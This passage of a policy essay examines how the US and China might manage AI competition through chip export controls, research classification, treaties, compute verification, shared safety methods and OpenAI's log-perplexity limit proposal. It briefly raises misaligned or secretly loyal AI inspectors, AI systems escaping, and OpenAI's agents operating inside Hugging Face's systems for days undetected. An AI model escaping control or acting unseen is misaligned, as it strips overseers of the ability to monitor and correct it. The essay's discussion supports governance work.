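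So openness doesn't guarantee safety, and a secret that nobody suspects can be safe for a long time. A country seems to be in the most danger when its rivals know it has a project but can't see what the project is doing. A superintelligence project would probably put a country in that position, because satellites can photograph its data centres and investors want to hear about its progress. But the countries that were attacked were all much weaker than their attackers. The United States and China would have to consider nuclear retaliation, which should make both less willing to attack.

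### What chip controls can do

Export controls can hold a rival back without any agreement or inspection of its laboratories. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

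On 16 November 2026 the American government issued a rule restricting remote access to American AI chips abroad (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, counted across linked data centres. Data centres already above this limit have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with some exceptions for American companies.

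A company that stays just below the limit could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. With 750 chips, that would take about five months. V3 is far behind the current frontier, but developers can train better models under the same limit as efficiency improves. Distillation also helps. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, in the report carried by The Straits Times, that it is attractive because one expensive answer from an American model can be reused many times.

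Enforcement also depends on politics. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

The new rule gives the American government information it lacked, since data centres abroad have to identify their customers. But chip controls lack the bargain at the centre of the NPT. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons gained a right to civilian nuclear technology, whereas China gets nothing in return for the chips it can't buy, so it has a strong reason to smuggle chips or make its own. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, is meant to add such a bargain. Member countries would regulate their own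 frontier developers and share the benefits of AI widely, while withholding chips from countries that stayed out.

### Classifying AI research

Controls on chips don't stop ideas from spreading. The American government could try to classify important AI research, as it did with nuclear research in 1946, but it would have to overcome the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

Mark and Scher think courts would probably treat training algorithms as speech, because people write them and discuss them with each other, but probably not weights, which are instructions that only a machine can use. They draw on the Bernstein case of the 1990s, in which courts sided with an academic who wanted to publish encryption software. That case doesn't bind other courts, so the question is still open. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could stop a company from releasing weights more easily than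 it could stop a researcher from publishing the training algorithm behind them.

Marking a paper secret also doesn't stop anyone from printing it. When newspapers obtained a secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971, the US government had to ask the courts to block publication, and it lost in the Supreme Court. Prosecuting someone after a leak may also reveal more secrets at trial.

Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that no AI system had yet demonstrated the direct, immediate and irreparable harm that would justify blocking publication in advance. The government could now point to the attack on Hugging Face, but one break-in falls far short of irreparable harm to the country. Its best evidence might be secret test results, but if it used them to keep the design hidden, it would have to reveal some of what an AI system can do.

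Other legal routes look easier. The government could require a licence before a company releases a model, provided the law set clear standards, officials decided quickly, companies could appeal to a court and the government had to justify any refusal. It can also use agreements to bind people who choose to join a secret project. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced an agreement that required a former CIA officer to submit his writings for review. Researchers who never signed such an agreement and everyone outside the United States would remain free to publish.

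### Treaties that restrict research

MIRI, where Scher works, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a certain size and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. On 16 chips, the V3 training run would take about 20 years. The treaty would also ban outright any research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. MIRI's researchers included this ban because better algorithms would otherwise let people do more and more with unregistered chips.

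A research ban does something that secrecy can't, because if it works, nobody gets the insight and nobody runs the risk.

But a ban on research is much harder to check than a limit on chips. A few people with laptops can make theoretical progress, so inspectors would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and spies. American courts would also apply the First Amendment to the ban, since a treaty can't override the Constitution. Hendrycks and colleagues object to moratoriums in general because armies want the abilities that a treaty would forbid, and each side would expect the other to carry on in secret. MIRI's researchers agree that a treaty needs strong verification and admit that governments don't yet have the will to adopt one.

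A RAND study, summarised in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), sets out seven possible American strategies, from a verified global halt to unrestrained competition. RAND does not choose between them because it thinks the best one depends on questions nobody can answer yet, such as how soon AI will become too dangerous and whether countries can restrain themselves. It therefore recommends spending money now on options that might be needed later, including technology to verify agreements. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks current American policy is closest to unrestrained competition.

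### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors could keep accounts of chips much as the IAEA keeps accounts of uranium. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record every chip as it left the factory. They could also visit data centres, install tamper-evident cameras and look for undeclared sites in satellite images. They could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing the signals it exchanges with several known places, which is usually enough to tell which country it is in.

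It is harder to find out what the chips are doing without reading the secret code. Hendrycks and colleagues describe chips that connect only to other approved chips, or that stop working unless they regularly receive a new authorisation code. They also suggest using an AI system to inspect the code inside the data centre and report only whether the site was keeping to the agreement. Unlike a human inspector, who would leave remembering what they had read, the AI system would never leave the building. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this could provide enough inspection to satisfy one side without exposing too much of the other.

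They call the idea speculative, and it has several difficulties. Both countries would have to trust the inspecting system, and each would suspect the other of having built a secret loyalty into it. The host country could show the system false code. The system would also have to be capable enough to understand a frontier training run, and a system that capable might itself be misaligned.

Training has also become harder to distinguish from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks much like serving customers. Inspectors would have to catch a forbidden run while it was happening, because afterwards anyone with access could copy the finished weights and move them elsewhere.

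Compute-based verification would also start late, with millions of advanced chips already in use and no complete record of where they are. This gap in the records shrinks as owners replace old chips. For now, inspectors could probably detect a very large training run in a known data centre, but would be much less likely to detect a medium-sized one at an unknown location.

### Sharing safety without sharing the design

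Rivals can sometimes help each other avoid accidents while keeping their designs secret. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In the early 1960s, American officials talked openly about these locks, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt them. Soviet engineers could use the basic idea without seeing an American warhead.

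In a 2024 study, Jeffrey Ding compared American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz, Ding found that success depended on trust and on how complex the technology was. A description can be enough to share a simple device, but a complex one requires engineers from both countries to work together, and each side may then learn things the other wanted to hide.

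AI safety methods probably also differ in how much they reveal when shared. For example, a developer can tell a rival to have one model read another's written reasoning and flag anything that looks wrong. The rival can do this with its own models and learns almost nothing about the developer's training methods. As with warnings about defects, a safety method that changes training is harder to share without revealing those methods. Methods that work on any model are therefore the best ones for competing countries to exchange first.

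Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, share conclusions rather than methods. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in December 2026 that OpenAI had announced it would allow some form of embedded evaluator, after Anthropic committed to having them. If countries used such evaluators to check on each other, each would want a say in who they were. The IAEA lets a country refuse particular inspectors for this reason.

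On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of how good its models are at an early stage of training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the average log-perplexity of models from GPT-3.5 onwards. To calculate it, a developer shows a model text it hasn't seen before and records the probability, p, that it gave to each piece of text that actually came next. The score over N pieces is

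log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_N),

so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that began producing important mathematical results scored about 0.76. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next piece. Pachocki expects further major new abilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a score they won't go beyond until they can understand and monitor their models better.

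OpenAI gave up some secrecy about its capabilities here but kept its design secret. Pachocki admits that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". The race models suggest that this could be dangerous between bitter rivals in a close race. But the figures could also make it possible to check a limit on development. An inspector could run the test on a rival's model in a secure room and leave with a single number.

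Log-perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, which the score doesn't measure. A developer could therefore respect a limit on log-perplexity and still build a much more dangerous model. The score also depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces.

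Comparing companies' scores is possible but difficult. Microsoft tested one of its own models on OpenAI's text and got 0.819, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief doesn't consider different laboratories' scores directly comparable. Pachocki hasn't proposed a first limit or a date. The score would be more useful alongside limits on computing power and tests of what finished models can do, because a developer would find it harder to get around all three.

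### What the United States and China have agreed

After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel to communicate about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the next exchange would take place by November, and links the timing to the leaders' planned meeting in Shenzhen.

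They met there on 19 November. The main result was an agreement that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself, whereas the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), mentioned only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control. At the summit, Trump also spoke against global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

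Like compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is hard to verify. A weapon with a human operator can look exactly like one without, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight. Neither country has offered inspections that would show which kind of weapon it has.

The incident channel requires less trust, because a government can warn a rival that an AI system has escaped without explaining how the system works. The governments announced the channel without saying which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to share, as the Greek news site InfoCom pointed out. They would do better to settle this before they need the channel. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for days before OpenAI knew, and a government that found foreign AI agents in its power grid might not wait that long for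 an explanation.
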